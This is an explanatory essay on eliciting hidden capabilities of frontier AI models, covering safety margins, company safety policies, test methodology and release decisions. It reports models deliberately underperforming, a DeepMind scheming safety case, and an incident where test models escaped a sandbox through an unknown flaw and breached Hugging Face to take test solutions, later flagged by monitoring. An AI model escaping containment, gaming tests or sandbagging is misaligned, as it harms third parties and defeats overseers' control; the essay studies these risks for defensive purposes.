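Testers can't prove that no better prompt exists, however long they search. The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy therefore calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. AI Lab Watch agrees, but objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". A developer deciding on a release needs to know the most that users could get from the model, and it can never clear any model if it treats every result as only a lower bound.

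AI Lab Watch suggests adding a *safety margin* to the result, meaning a cautious estimate of how much better elicitation could raise it. If the best measured score is $\hat E$, the margin is $\delta$ and the capability threshold is $T$, the developer can make an inability argument only if

$$\hat E+\delta<T$$

M scored 38% with prompts and tools, below the 50% threshold. The developer could argue that M is safe as a hosted product that users can't fine-tune only if it expects better prompts and tools to add less than 12 percentage points.

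It is hard to say whether a 12-point margin is enough. Changing two settings in OpenAI's API raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles by about 30 points. A tester who had used only the official software would have needed a margin larger than that, while one who had already tried both settings could have used a smaller one. A developer could estimate a suitable margin by checking how far outsiders improved on its test results for earlier models.

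A margin in percentage points is least informative when the score is close to zero. A model that fails every task may need only one more tool to solve half of them, or it may be far from solving any. Scoring the intermediate steps helps distinguish these cases, as it did in the laboratory trial.

An upper bound obtained this way is a forecast and may be wrong. It is still more useful than a test score alone, because the developer has to state how much improvement it expects, and others can later check whether that forecast was right.

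### What an inability argument takes for granted

A safety margin allows for incomplete elicitation, but an inability argument can also fail for other reasons. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out three assumptions behind any such argument about an existing model:

- The testers have considered every way in which the model could cause the harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task.
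- The testers have adequately brought out the model's abilities.

The second assumption is easy to get wrong. Testers usually replace the dangerous task with a harmless substitute, or *proxy*. A failure on the proxy is reassuring only if an attacker has no way to do the dangerous task without the skill the proxy tests.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions when the risk is misuse by people. When eliciting capabilities, testers can give themselves advantages over attackers, such as using a model without safety training and fine-tuning it, while the public gets only monitored access. Publishing the weights removes most of this advantage, because anyone can then fine-tune the model.

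For harm that a model causes by acting on its own, the developer can't decide how many resources to put into testing by looking at the resources human attackers have. Testers would have to get close to the model's "true limit", and Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently show that they had. The model might also deliberately underperform, or find a way to cause harm that no human would think of.

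Barnett and Thiergart add seven assumptions for developers who use today's tests to predict what the next model can do. The developer has to anticipate new threats and know which simpler skills must appear before the dangerous one. It needs valid tests of those skills, adequate elicitation, and enough of a gap between the simpler skills and the dangerous one to stop in time. It also has to track everything that makes models more capable and use that to forecast accurately. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to declare and justify all these assumptions, and to halt development where they can't. Their proposal goes well beyond the case for testing, but the list is useful even to those who reject the proposal.

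*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how much can depend on such assumptions. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests suggested Gemini lacked at least one of these.

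The reviewers praised the company for publishing a clear argument, but they found no definition of severe harm and no account of which tools the model would have. The company also didn't explain what would make the argument out of date, although developers work to improve some of the abilities in question to make products more useful.

The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm takes exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither case involved hiding. The examples are imperfect because both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike case shows that a single change to a widely used system can cause enormous damage. A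 low stealth score would not rule out that kind of harm, even if the stealth test used more prompts.

### Time, money and staff

Some elicitation is cheap. The search through 320 prompt layouts described earlier cost less than $10 per task, and fine-tuning on a few demonstrations costs little compared with training a model. Experiments with people can take far more money and time. METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

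Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so they can't run such a trial for each model. METR suggests running trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year, to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. It thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

For a hosted model, even some of the quicker tests may be able to wait until after release. AI Lab Watch notes that OpenAI has rushed tests to avoid delaying a model. It says delay has significant drawbacks and is usually unnecessary, and it prefers a safety margin to rushing to finish every test before release. This makes sense where the developer can still add safeguards later. For downloadable weights, a test that finishes after release can warn the public but cannot affect the release decision.

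### When the test does the damage

The third premise also assumes that the test is safe. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had broken into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability internally and wanted to estimate the most they could do, so it had reduced their refusals and left out the filters it uses in its products.

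The test environment had no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software they used to install packages, used it to reach the internet, and took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI's evidence suggests that the models were only trying to get a high score.

Reducing the refusals made the test more informative but also more dangerous, and it harmed a company that had no part in it. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this to an aeroplane crashing into bystanders during a test flight. Tech Policy Press reported that systems from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked third parties during testing. An employee could also misuse a version with few refusals, or an outsider could steal it.

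These incidents are a strong argument against careless testing. Skipping the test would have left the ability in the models, where it might have appeared later under less supervision. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) points out that people at OpenAI had reduced the safety limits, designed the enclosure and supplied the tool the models used to get out of it. Someone could have reviewed and changed each of those decisions.

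Better monitoring could also help. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what had happened, so the replay is only moderate evidence that the system would catch something new. In September, the system took less than 15 minutes to flag a real case in which a model had reached the internet during training.

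Such protection takes substantial computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A developer should include such overhead when deciding whether it has the resources to test a model's hacking ability. Testing a model without tools on written biology questions involves much less danger of this kind, although the answers themselves may be sensitive.

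### Safeguards without a finding

A developer could also skip the search, assume that the model has the dangerous capability, and apply safeguards. If the developer would do this regardless of the test results, the fourth premise is false.

AI companies already take some precautions before they have proof that a model is dangerous. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August 2026 while it was still deciding whether the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. METR recommends developing safeguards before a trial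 shows they are needed, because good filters take months to build.

The developer's safety argument then has to change. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a hypothetical developer accepts that its model could help with serious harm and argues that its safeguards reduce the risk to that of a less capable model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that many doubts that would defeat a case based only on the model's inability to help with such harm matter less when the case relies mainly on safeguards.

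Developers still need capability tests when a model has safeguards. The developer in the 2025 example learned from testing that its model is dangerous, and it needs an estimate of what attackers could achieve if they got past the safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* likewise argues that tests of the underlying model help a company plan for the worst case.

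A simple calculation shows when the search is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has the capability, $L$ the expected loss from releasing such a model without safeguards, and $C$ the cost of the safeguards, including lost benefits to legitimate users. Let $K$ be the cost of the search and $s$ the probability that it finds the capability if the model has it. The expected loss is $pL$ without safeguards and $C$ if the developer always applies them. If it searches first and applies them only after a finding, the expected loss is

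$$K+psC+p(1-s)L$$

The table uses invented numbers, with $p=0.2$, $s=0.9$ and $K=1$.

| Situation | $C$ | $L$ | No safeguards | Always apply them | Search first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, limited harm | 10 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Hosted model, serious harm | 10 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Hosted model, catastrophic harm | 10 | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 22.8 |
| Downloadable weights, catastrophic harm | 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 39 |

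For the hosted model with catastrophic harm, always applying safeguards is best, because the search misses one capability in ten and each miss leads to an extremely large loss. If the search found 99% of such capabilities, searching first would be better, with an expected loss of about 5. For downloadable weights, $C$ is much higher. Users can remove refusals and run the model without filters, so the only dependable safeguard is to withhold the weights, which would be a large loss if the model turned out to be harmless.

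The calculation assumes that safeguards always work, that the search never raises a false alarm and that the test does no harm. It also treats searching and safeguarding as alternatives, although a developer can do both. The developer could apply safeguards first and relax them if a thorough search finds nothing, or use the search results to improve them.

For hacking, $C$ may be large even for a hosted model, because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI argued that security teams should have capable models to find weaknesses first, and it gave Hugging Face access through a programme for trusted users. A developer that blocks everything that might help an attacker also blocks this work. With good test results, it can restrict the specific abilities that worry it and give vetted defenders more access.

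Biology has a similar problem, since filters sometimes block legitimate scientific questions. METR expects developers to reduce these errors if they introduce filters early and learn from customers' complaints. Filters also don't always stop people who want dangerous information. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. This figure counts people who didn't mention a problem, so it only roughly measures how well the safeguards worked.

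Searching for hidden capabilities can also raise false alarms. By early 2025, models were beating experts on biology tests, yet the laboratory trial that summer found no significant benefit to novices. The safeguards that companies introduced that year may have been premature, but the trial was too small to establish this, and newer models give better advice. A developer that treats every high test score as proof of danger will sometimes add safeguards that aren't needed. When the possible harm is catastrophic, it may reasonably accept quite a few such mistakes.

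### What to publish

A successful search produces information that an attacker could use, such as a working prompt or a set of training examples. Even knowing that a capability exists may encourage people to look for it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They published their overall results because they thought hiding the evidence would make it harder for others to prepare, but they left out operational detail. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of security and virology experts assess the risks before publication. Barnett and Thiergart similarly want developers' assumptions published only where this wouldn't alert attackers to new threats.

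In most cases, a developer can publish the score, the kind of method and the effort involved, and show the prompts only to vetted reviewers. Outsiders then can't reproduce the result, which is a real drawback when the company has a stake in it. The danger of publishing the details mainly affects how a developer should report a finding. It isn't a good reason to avoid testing, because attackers may find the same prompt without telling anyone.

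### The version that survives

The argument supports searching for capabilities that could cause severe harm before a developer takes a step it can't reverse. The search should use methods that likely attackers have the resources to use, and the developer should then add a safety margin for what it may have missed. The argument doesn't establish that a model is safe once it has passed varied tests.

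The case for testing before release is strongest when the weights will be downloadable. The developer can still stop the release if testing reveals a problem, but can't correct a mistake afterward. Because many people will be able to fine-tune the model, the tests have to include fine-tuning. If the developer can't justify its argument that the model lacks the capability, even with a safety margin, it should keep the weights closed.

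If a hosted model could contribute to a catastrophe, it is better to apply safeguards first and also search for hidden capabilities, since the results will show where the safeguards need to be stronger. If the model can attack computer systems by itself, the developer should do the search before its own staff use the model widely, and in an isolated environment designed on the assumption that the model will try to escape. To assess practical laboratory skills, developers should run quick tests before release and regular trials with people afterwards.

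The argument is much weaker for a hosted model whose possible harms are limited or slow to develop. A modest search with prompts and tools, followed by monitoring and further tests after release, may be enough. If the concern is that a model might deceive its developers or act against them, a search is worthwhile because it may reveal that ability, but a failed search can't show that the model lacks it.

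Model M's tasks are hazardous, and its prompts-and-tools score is only 12 points below the threshold. The developer could reasonably offer M as a hosted product with strong safeguards while its testers keep looking for better methods. It should not publish the weights, because fine-tuning has already taken M past the threshold.

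## What developers promise and how well they test

Several large AI companies have promised in writing to look for capabilities that an ordinary test would miss. The promises differ in how hard the testers must try, and it is often hard to tell from the companies' test reports whether the testers tried hard enough.

### Who has promised what

By December 2025, twenty companies had agreed to publish a safety policy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR compared the twelve policies then available and found commitments on elicitation in seven, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42. It found none in the policies of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA.

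The omission matters most at xAI and Magic, because both companies set capability thresholds and, unlike most of the others, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. A number makes a threshold clear, but a model can easily score below it if nobody is required to look for better prompts and tools.

The table lists the promises of the six largest companies, in the versions that METR compared. Several promises refer to a *threat model*, a description of who might use the model to cause harm and how.

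| Company | Whose effort the testers should match | Fine-tuning | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Realistic attackers | At least basic fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions and uses tools | Testers use models without safety training |
| OpenAI (version 2) | The attacker in the threat model, at the high end of what the company expects | Yes, if the company will release the weights | Testers use a version that almost never refuses |
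| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | People who will build systems with the model | No explicit promise, but testers add scaffolds and other improvements | No explicit promise, but the thresholds assume no safeguards |
| Meta | The particular attacker in each threat scenario | No explicit promise, but testers allow for available tools and scaffolds | No explicit promise |
| Microsoft | The attackers in its threat models | Yes, on the capability under test | No explicit promise |
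| Amazon | No particular attacker, since the aim is to find the model's outer limits | No explicit promise | Amazon tests the safeguards separately |

Suppose each of these companies had trained Model M and set its threshold at 50%. Microsoft's testers would fine-tune M on the hazardous tasks, and it would score 61%, crossing the threshold even as a hosted product. OpenAI's testers would fine-tune M only if the company planned to release the weights, so a hosted M would score 38%. At Google DeepMind, the result would depend on whether the testers thought people building on M were likely to fine-tune it.

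OpenAI's rule is close to the one Tse and colleagues recommend, and both depend on the weights staying secret. Anthropic was more cautious on this point in its version 2.2, where it told testers to assume that someone might steal the weights.

Microsoft's policy also shows how easily testers can mistake a refusal for inability. It rates models from low to critical by how much they help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that does not respond to questions about such attacks is rated low, so, read literally, the policy would give the lowest rating to a very knowledgeable model with good refusal training. Microsoft probably doesn't intend this reading, since it also promises to bring out a model's full capabilities, but a tester short of time could adopt it.

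G42 promises to overcome refusals, and it may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages. Testing in those languages would help find an ability that appears in only one language, if the model was built for that language.

None of these promises specifies a number of hours, prompts or dollars. The company decides whether a "realistic attacker" is a student with a free weekend or an organised group with a year, so two companies could keep the same promise and get very different scores.

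### From a demonstration to a risk report

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, required the company to show that researchers with resources similar to a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. The testers had to account for jailbreaks, stolen weights, and what an attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. This was an inability argument with the burden of proof on Anthropic, so the company had not met the requirement if its researchers hadn't tried hard enough to tell whether the model could produce such results.

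Such a demonstration is easiest when a model is plainly incapable. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic had already decided not to rely on those judgments alone. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

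Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed two weeks later. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models, and roadmaps that set out its safety goals. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for automating AI research and made explicit that Anthropic may pause development even where the policy doesn't require it. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, from 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 mention no change to elicitation.

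The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how different the new kind of argument is. Anthropic makes eight claims about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Only the first is about what the models can't do. It says they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", presumably the skill to do serious damage unnoticed. Most of the others are about how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether monitoring and other controls would limit the harm. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

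This kind of argument suits a capable model better than the old one did, because it can still hold when one test turns out to be weak. But it makes it harder to tell when the elicitation was inadequate. Under version 2.2, a reviewer could compare the test records with a stated requirement, whereas a Risk Report can conclude that overall risk is low even if the testers made little effort, as long as the other claims look strong.

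Outside review therefore matters more than it used to. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on behalf of METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the process. They expect different terms for future reviews. Reviewers who only read a report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't discover a prompt that the company's own testers missed.

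### A framework due for replacement

OpenAI's current promise is in its April 2025 framework. Its testers are supposed to use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available. In August 2026, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after Astra had come close to the "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it concluded that Astra had reached that threshold, and it does not appear to have published the new version by November.

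The framework's rewrite matters for elicitation because the July breach of Hugging Face began in the kind of test the framework calls for. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes sandboxes for research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use; and protection against misuse after release. A new framework could sensibly keep the promise to elicit a model's full ability and also state how well isolated a test must be before it starts.

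### How to run a search properly

METR's *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) and AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments describe what developers would have to do to keep such promises. Much of this is ordinary experimental practice, and it can change test results enough to matter.

Testers begin by writing down the elicitation budget of the attacker they are imitating. If they choose the attacker after seeing the scores, they will be tempted to choose one who would have failed.

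They then divide the tasks into two sets. They use the *development tasks* to look for good prompts, tools and training methods, and they leave the *test tasks* alone until they have settled on a method. Without this separation, luck raises the score. Suppose that the testers try 20 set-ups on 50 development tasks, and that every set-up really succeeds 30% of the time. If the results are independent, each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of

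$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{50}}\approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the true rate, so the best set-up will appear to succeed 42% of the time. On new tasks it will drop back to about 30%.

The 42% is a poor guide even for a developer worried about underestimating a model, because the set-up that produced it may have won by luck rather than by being the best, and nobody can tell how far to trust its score. The test result may still be too low, because testers need one method that works across many tasks, whereas an attacker usually has a single goal and can adapt every prompt to it.

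Before the search begins, the testers also remove the model's refusals and make sure that it can use the scaffold's tools. A model that keeps writing commands in the wrong format will fail nearly every task, regardless of its knowledge of the subject. Under AISI's protocol, the testers then run the search as a series of experiments, comparing each change with a baseline to see which ones help.

After running the test tasks, the testers read the failed attempts. METR distinguishes real failures, where the model lacks a skill, from *spurious failures*, which a modest amount of further work would fix. If a model misunderstands how a piece of software works, that is probably a real failure. If the scaffold cut off a command's output before the model could read it, the failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

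Suppose M solves 38 of 100 test tasks. In seven of the 62 failures, the scaffold cut off some output, and in five, M ran out of time while still making progress. The testers should fix the scaffold, extend the time limit and rerun these 12 tasks without giving M hints about the answers. If M solves half of them, its score rises to 44%. If it solves all of them, it reaches the 50% threshold, so reading the transcripts could change the outcome without any new prompts. If there is no time for a rerun, the testers can report both 38% and 50%, and the developer should base its decision on the higher figure.

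Whether a failure counts as real or spurious depends partly on judgment, and the company has a stake in how its testers decide. It helps to ask whether a competent user who saw the same transcript would know what to fix. Two people can also classify the failures separately, without knowing how close the model is to its threshold.

The last and least developed step is to add a safety margin for improvements that users will make later, such as better prompts and tools. These improvements are at least as hard to predict as the effects of scale. Anthropic's first policy called for a related buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. Its techniques couldn't give confident predictions, so it had relied on observations and rough estimates.

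### What the test reports reveal

Anthropic most clearly admitted to weak elicitation in the same October 2024 review, after a year under its first policy. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as *chain-of-thought prompting*, which asks the model to reason step by step, and *best-of-N sampling*, which keeps the best of several answers. Anthropic said it had disclosed the omissions in its internal report, believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and had begun to track such gaps systematically.

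The omitted techniques can improve a model's results substantially. If a model solves a task on 10% of attempts, the best of ten independent answers will be correct 65% of the time, and Davidson and colleagues' review had already shown how much step-by-step reasoning could add. Anthropic may still have been right that the omissions didn't change its conclusions, since a model can improve a great deal and remain well below a threshold. But it didn't say publicly which tests were affected or by how much, so outsiders couldn't check.

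The review also shows that deadlines can conflict with careful elicitation. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were still refining their elicitation. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A three-day delay for better tests is reasonable, but a six-month interval is harder to defend when capabilities are improving quickly, because a model or the tools around it can change a lot before the next required test.

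Public reports have not always explained what the scores mean. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 critique, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't say why their results indicate safety, even when the scores look high. The criticism applies especially to tests of biological threats and hacking. In one of the post's examples, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on three simulated computer networks but reported only that it generally did better on all of them than its predecessor, which had already passed two. Google DeepMind's models scored low enough on hacking tests to suggest that they were safe, but the company didn't state its threshold or what result would change its mind.

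Those models are long out of date, but some of the same problems remain. In late 2026, Anthropic had expert teams use Claude Mythos 5.2 on two demanding scientific exercises, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes the system card at length. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

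The teams also ran into significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed at least partly to its products and the model's use of tools. By METR's standard, some of these may be spurious failures, in which case the feasibility scores understate what the teams could have achieved with better software. The system card also describes failures that look real, such as poor judgment about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Fixing the software and repeating the exercise would show how much each kind of failure contributed. Zvi thinks this small improvement is unlikely to have made the model dangerous, but he complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have triggered the next threshold.

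Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria from established risk management in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The totals ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion could reach 52%. Elicitation is only a small part of these totals. The scores also measure what companies write, which may be much better or worse than their testing. They are therefore better evidence of how much the public can hold a company to than of how well it tests.

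### Results with and without safeguards

One remedy is for developers to publish test results for the model from both before and after they add safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that companies rarely do this. It proposes requiring them to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies, and calls for standard test methods and a minimum level of detail in public reports.

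Suppose M scores 38% on the hazardous tasks without safeguards and 2% with them. A reader who sees only the 2% can't tell M apart from a harmless model that would score 2% either way. This matters if someone publishes a jailbreak, because M might then return to 38% while the harmless model would stay at 2%. If the reader sees only the 38%, they can't tell whether M has effective safeguards or none.

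One pair of numbers may not be enough when a developer offers the same model as more than one product. Anthropic, for example, offers the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 under a second name, Fable 5.2, with stricter safeguards, mainly for biology and hacking. A full account would need one result for the model without safeguards and a separate result for each product.

Companies might object that attackers could see from a high score on the test without safeguards that a model is worth breaking. Giving the details to a government body or publishing a range instead of an exact score would reduce that danger. Neither measure makes the 2% reliable, because it also depends on how hard the testers tried to get past the safeguards, so a developer has to choose an elicitation budget for both tests. If the testers made each request once and recorded the refusal, M's score with a persistent user could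 be much higher.

### Why one prompt per test is too few

Anthropic's research post *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) addresses the problem of persistent users. It is about propensity, in particular whether a model responds to a request in a way that makes harm more likely, and doesn't measure hidden capabilities. Still, its criticism of tests that use a single prompt is directly relevant to any claim that safeguards prevent users from accessing a capability.

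Ryan, citing the post in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that people often get harmful information out of a model gradually. A model may handle the first message well and still give a bad answer to the fifth. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user prepares a romance scam while claiming to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Many of the questions seem harmless individually, but together they reveal the scam.

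Anthropic therefore recommends that a second AI model play the user and react to each answer, so that the conversation can develop differently every time, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. The model under test fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. A model with a 2% chance of failing on each message would fail 2% of single-prompt tests but nearly 10% of five-message conversations, even if the user learns nothing from earlier answers. If the user does learn and later messages become more effective, the gap will be wider.

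Capability testers could use the same method with a different scoring rule. The simulated user would point out errors, paste in the results of failed attempts and ask for corrections, and the model would succeed if the conversation ended with a working solution. A single-prompt test counts a mistake in the first answer as a failure, but a real user would often report the mistake and get a better answer. The simulated user must know no more than the attacker it represents, because an expert's corrections could supply ability the model lacks.

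Anthropic warns that scores may depend on whether a question is multiple-choice and on the order of the options, and it wants companies to document their settings so that others can repeat the test. It also recommends checking automatic judges against human experts. A judge may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also contains the dangerous information.

OpenAI has reached a similar view of fixed tests. Its *How we measure alignment* describes combining them with observations of real use and with AI agents that actively try to provoke misbehaviour. Fixed tests also become outdated, because a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. In one study, models that often reasoned about how a test worked respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the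 tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even though they did not accurately predict how often models would misbehave.

Safer test environments may make models look less capable than they are. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many of the evaluations that give models internet access, and it added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still need a connection. The precaution is reasonable, but customers use these models with internet access, and a model that can't look anything up may fail tasks it could otherwise complete. A developer that tests offline should supply local copies of the websites and software a user would have, or widen its safety margin to account for their absence.

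## How capability findings have changed releases

Capability tests have led developers to delay models, restrict who can use them and add safeguards. In most of the best-known cases, testers removed the model's refusals, gave it suitable tools, and found that it did well on the tests. The main exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before publishing the weights, the company trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible.

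Refusals and filters hide most dangerous abilities from ordinary customers, so almost any dangerous ability counts as a hidden capability. The cases differ in how much testers had to do beyond removing the refusals.

### Claude Opus 4: too close to the line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, without having established that the model needed it. The standard was required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All its earlier models had run under the weaker ASL-2 standard. The launch was the first real test of the company's policy, as Perrigo wrote in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

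Most of the tests were *rule-out evaluations*. A low score is evidence that the model is below the threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it is above it. *Rule-in evaluations*, which are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, are harder to run and usually involve trials with people. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the testers tried to elicit its capabilities by using a helpful-only version when they had one, usually letting it reason at length, and giving it search and specialist tools. They also read the model's failed attempts and rewrote their prompts to address them.

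In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, and those with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model covered by the same system card, scored 42%.

| Test | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to internet only | 2.53 times | 1.70 times | Up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk |
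| Virology task 1, from five attempts | 83% | 55% | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in |
| Virology task 2, from five attempts | 72% | 63.5% | The same |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

Opus 4's result in the planning trial was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable. But the groups were small, and the company gives a margin of error of 13 percentage points for both averages. True averages of 20% and 60%, a threefold improvement, would fall within those margins. Opus 4 also scored above the upper line on one of the virology tasks. On the other hand, everyone in the planning trial made critical errors, and Opus 4 did slightly worse on the weapons questions than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

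Anthropic concluded that it could rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4, but not ASL-3. It released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, so the tests did not change how that model was released. The Sonnet 4 decision still took some judgment, because the model scored above the rule-out threshold on both virology tasks, and the planning trial had used an earlier version that was probably weaker than the final one. Anthropic gave more weight to the overall pattern, including outside experts' view that Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7.

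The tests also show that no single elicitation method is always best. On the first virology task, the final versions of the models did better than the helpful-only versions, so testing only the helpful-only versions would have underestimated the models' ability. On questions about creative biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but scored 81% when graders took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic relied on the average because an attacker could not easily tell which answer was best. That is reasonable for a novice, but an expert could probably discard some of the bad answers.

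The new safeguards included filters that check messages to and from the model in real time, at first only for biological weapons. Anthropic also began paying researchers to report jailbreaks, and exempted vetted organisations from some of the filters. It required two people to authorise access to the model's weights and limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that the weights would be harder to steal.

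It is less clear that the test results caused the decision. The system card attributes it to the failure to rule out a need for ASL-3 protections. But according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to apply these protections to its next top model whether or not they proved necessary, because it wanted practice with them before they became essential. The results for Opus 4 probably confirmed an existing plan. They also reflected a stronger model more than a newly discovered prompt, since Opus 4 outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on the same trial.

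Ho and Berg (2025) took this decision as their starting point in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic itself considers a written plan a much weaker test than a real attempt, which would also require materials, practical skill and persistence.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy at the time applied the stronger standard both to models that had reached a threshold and to models that it had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic therefore had to establish that a model was far enough below the threshold before relying on ordinary protections, rather than keep those protections until tests showed that the model was dangerous.

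Whether a developer requires proof of danger or proof of safety matters most when test results are inconclusive. Suppose a model scores 65% on a task where a score below 50% rules an ability out and a score above 80% rules it in. A developer that acts only on proof of danger would change nothing, while one that requires proof of safety would strengthen its protections until further tests settle the question. Requiring proof of safety also means adding protections to a model that nobody has tested properly, so a developer can't avoid them by running weak tests.

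"Rule out" has to mean something short of proof. One way to define it uses the earlier comparison of searching and safeguarding, in which $p$ is the probability that the model has the capability, $L$ the loss from releasing it without safeguards, and $C$ the cost of the safeguards. Safeguards that work are worth having when

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

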